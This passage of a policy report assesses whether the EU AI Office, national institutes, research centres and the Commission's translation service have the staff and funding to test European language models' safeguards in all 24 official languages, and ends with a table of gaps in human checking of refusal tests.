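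The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first information requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not mention any requests about how well safeguards work in different languages.

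The Act's systemic-risk rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Most public European models fall below this threshold. Training Prelude, for example, took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. By the same rule, a 400-billion-parameter model crosses the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than half the number used to train Prelude. EUROPA will therefore probably come under the systemic-risk rules, unless its design uses only some of its parameters for each token.

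For a smaller model, the developer's duties mainly concern documentation and copyright. The AI Office could check compliance with those duties, but that would give it little reason to measure how often the model refuses requests in Slovenian. It needs no legal power to download and test Apertus or EuroLLM, but it has limited staff and more dangerous models to examine.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Only one of the office's six units is the "AI Safety" unit, which would have about 20 people if the units were the same size. These people have relevant technical experience. According to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks.

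According to Mondaq, the AI Office oversees models and the AI systems that developers build on their own models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other systems. If an Estonian company builds a customer-service chatbot on Apertus, the Estonian authority, which has staff who speak Estonian, is responsible for it.

Money may be the harder constraint for national authorities. In 2025 Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A shared facility could help smaller countries. In 2024 the European Commission invited proposals for a pilot of such "Union testing facilities", which was to produce tested tools, training material for national authorities and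 recommendations for a permanent service. A common multilingual test would fit that purpose well.

### What the AI Office is buying

The AI Office has also hired outside help through a tender worth €9.08 million, split into six contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Five of the contracts each cover one kind of systemic risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth pays for software and cloud infrastructure to test AI agents.

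The AI Office's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025), sets out much the same work for each of the five risk contractors. They hold workshops to describe how the harm could happen and set thresholds for concern, then build new tests and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure for reporting results, brief the AI Office on new developments and, on request, run more complex evaluations such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

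Three of the lead contractors have announced their work:

| Lot | Lead | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI |
| Cyberattacks | Capgemini | Wavestone, LNE |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has its own three-year contract and will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. The Technopolis project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. The details come from FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), ITPro's report on Capgemini, and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

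These projects are less than a year old, and the announcements describe plans, not results. Outsiders may never see much of what the contractors deliver, because the tender notice requires the new evaluation tools to be private to the Commission. Keeping them private makes sense for tests that developers might otherwise train on, but it means a laboratory in Riga cannot use them to test a Latvian chatbot.

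The tender notice names no test language. ITPro reports that the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the Act, does not specify how to test systems. A detailed language requirement is therefore unlikely, although developers could decide that a thorough risk assessment requires one.

Languages matter more for some lots than for others. Manipulation and discrimination depend on local language and disputes, so testing only in English would miss much of what the contractors are supposed to find. For CBRN, measuring uplift requires a separate baseline in each language, as the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out. The partners in the table come mostly from France, the Netherlands, Germany, the UK and the US. They may well employ or hire Polish and Romanian speakers, but nothing in the announcements suggests that partners were chosen to cover Europe's languages.

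The contracts let the AI Office request evaluations, so it could probably order a test of manipulation in Hungarian without a new tender. An evenly divided lot has about €500,000 a year. The full reading of one model's answers in 24 languages would cost about a ninth of that.

### Other EU plans for evaluation

The AI Office is also working out who should count as a qualified external evaluator. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications of organisations that evaluate models with systemic risk. Applicants had to show experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential work on AI governance. The criteria did not include language skills, which is understandable for a workshop on general standards, but the standards could easily leave them out too. The workshop report is the Commission's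 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

If the final requirements said that evaluators must have native speakers of every language they report on, developers of the largest models, probably including EUROPA's, would have to pay for those speakers. This might create a market for Estonian or Greek evaluators that builders of smaller models could also use.

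Research funding has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a Horizon Europe call, does not require any project to work in more than one language. It asks for tests that uncover hidden abilities and for methods that explain how these arise. Projects must include social scientists, and must either share their benchmarks with developers and policymakers or explain how others can get the results.

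The European Commission (2026) made a larger commitment in July 2026, when it presented a plan on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The Commission promises to help set up an EU evaluation capacity that would strengthen third-party testing of AI models and support the AI Office. The plan concerns cyberattacks, so multilingual refusal tests are unlikely to be the first priority. But an organisation with permanent staff, computing time and a list of paid reviewers could add them at modest cost.

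### National institutes and research centres

The governments' joint exercise, in which the EU and France took part, covered only two official EU languages, but its division of work would suit a European test. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, then sent each partner the answers and an annotation guide. Each partner labelled the answers in one to three languages. Australia and Japan also repeated the runs in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese on their own systems.

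A European version could work the same way, with one central technical team and two readers in each country. Countries like Malta and Estonia would then not need to build their own testing institutes. The central team would have to hide the judge's labels from the readers more strictly than the exercise did.

Several European institutions could host such a team or supply readers:

- *Spain.* The Barcelona Supercomputing Center already runs adversarial tests in three languages, so a small grant for human labels would help there more than new technology would.
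- *Poland.* Krasnodębska and Kusa, two of the three researchers behind RefusEU, have both worked at NASK, a state research institute that specialises in cybersecurity. They would still need native speakers to read the answers.
- *France.* LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, is part of Capgemini's consortium on cyberattacks. It has long experience of independent testing, which is rare among organisations that evaluate language models.
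- *Switzerland.* The MSafeTemp researchers at ETH Zurich have covered more European languages than anyone else, but they would need outside readers for most of them.

This group is not fully independent, since the Swiss and Spanish teams tested models from their own institutions. Builders could easily address this by testing one another's models, as the ETH Zurich group did with EuroLLM-22B. Salamandra's developers already run Teuken on ordinary language tasks, so they could add refusal tests with little extra work.

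### The Commission's translators

The largest pool of language expertise in the EU institutions is DG Translation, which built the EU Institutional LLM. *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* (Ellinides, 2026) reports that it translates about 2.5 million pages a year into and out of all 24 official languages. Translating the joint exercise's prompts into the 22 missing languages would produce 15,378 prompts, or 0.6% of a year's output even if each prompt filled a whole page.

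DG Translation has already organised a multilingual benchmark, EU MMLU. Student project managers coordinated the work, and the department's language units advised on terminology. The department plans to add the eight official languages still missing and has published quality criteria for such benchmarks. According to Slator, its long-term aim is "a standard for multilingual AI evaluation in Europe".

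Little of this serves safety testing directly. A program can score EU MMLU's multiple-choice answers, but safety tests produce free text that someone has to read, and reading is the expensive part. Professional translators also spend most of their time on legislation and official reports, so they may not know the colloquial or abusive language typical of harmful requests, such as how a Lithuanian teenager would phrase a threat.

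EU MMLU can still help testers interpret a safety score. If a model does badly on it in one language, a low attack success rate in that language may only mean that the model understands the language poorly.

The students may be the more useful resource. LocReport's *European Commission Invites Translation Students to Help Evaluate AI Language Models*, a summary of a Slator article, reports that in March DG Translation invited students from the European Master's in Translation network to assess AI models across EU languages. Such students know their languages well and could learn a labelling guide in a day or two. They would need training, pay, the freedom to decline disturbing material and someone to talk to afterwards. Few will know enough chemistry to judge a CBRN answer, so they are better suited to judging answers about everyday harms.

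The Commission also has its own reason to test in every language. As Ellinides points out, EU citizens have a right to write to official EU bodies in any official language and get a reply in the same language. If the Commission ever uses its own model to draft those replies, it would be responsible for any weak safeguards in Maltese. But DG Translation should not be the only judge of a model it built, so the labels for that model should come from outside the department.

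### Whether Europe has enough capacity

The strongest argument that existing capacity is adequate is that the expensive tests may be unnecessary. Most public models are probably too small to give an attacker much help, and free prompts, free judges and a few hours of computing are enough to spot a language with very weak safeguards. Spending €56,000 on readers for every release could therefore be out of proportion to the risk. A paper in *Science* by the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre addresses the general question of how evaluations can give useful information about risks without imposing too heavy a burden (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026).

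This argument works best for large weaknesses. For example, an automatic test found that Llama-3.1-8B is weak in Latvian, and the weakness is too large for judge errors to explain. A developer whose model had that result would know enough to start fixing it.

Relying on the judge works badly for claims that a model is safe, because the judge missed many unacceptable answers in Japanese. If it flags 1% of Maltese answers as unacceptable, the true rate could be several times as high, and a Maltese speaker would have to read some of the answers to find out. A model's small size is also less reassuring for everyday harms, because a small model can write an abusive message about a neighbour as easily as a large one.

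More testing is also needed as use grows, because hundreds of companies may fine-tune a public model and each version would need its own test. The companies can't all hire native speakers, so most will rely on automatic judges. This makes it more important that someone has checked those judges properly once in each language.

The table shows the progress of human checking so far. The second column covers the studies discussed in earlier sections, and some institutes may have done unpublished work.

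| Languages | Human checks so far | What a tester still needs |
|---|---|---|
| English, French | Government annotators labelled answers in the joint exercise | More than a few annotators |
| German, Spanish | Native speakers labelled 100 answers in each language | Larger samples, labelled without sight of the judge's verdict |
| Czech, Italian, Lithuanian, Polish, Portuguese, Slovak, Slovenian | A reviewer read RefusEU answers translated into English | Labels from native speakers |
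| Latvian | As above, and a native speaker read 19 prompts that GPT-4o had answered | Labels for a full set of answers |
| Bulgarian, Croatian, Greek | Volunteers rated MSafeTemp prompts, but no answers | Labels for answers, and a second opinion on the prompts |
| Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Romanian, Swedish | None | Checks of both prompts and answers |
| Irish, Maltese | None | The same, from a much smaller pool of speakers |
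| Basque, Catalan, Galician | None | The same, and for Catalan a judge that handles the language better than Llama Guard 3 |

Europe can already screen its public models in every official language, but it can't yet confirm that they are safe in most of those languages. The main obstacle is the lack of an organisation tasked with recruiting readers, training them to the same criteria and keeping them available from one model to the next. Money is a smaller obstacle, since a full reading for all five builders' models would cost about a tenth of annual spending under the AI Office's tender. DG Translation has the contacts, the AI Office has the technical staff, and several research centres have the test sets.

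EUROPA is due in June 2027. Readers would have to be ready by the spring to test it before its release, which leaves about half a year to find readers for all 24 languages.
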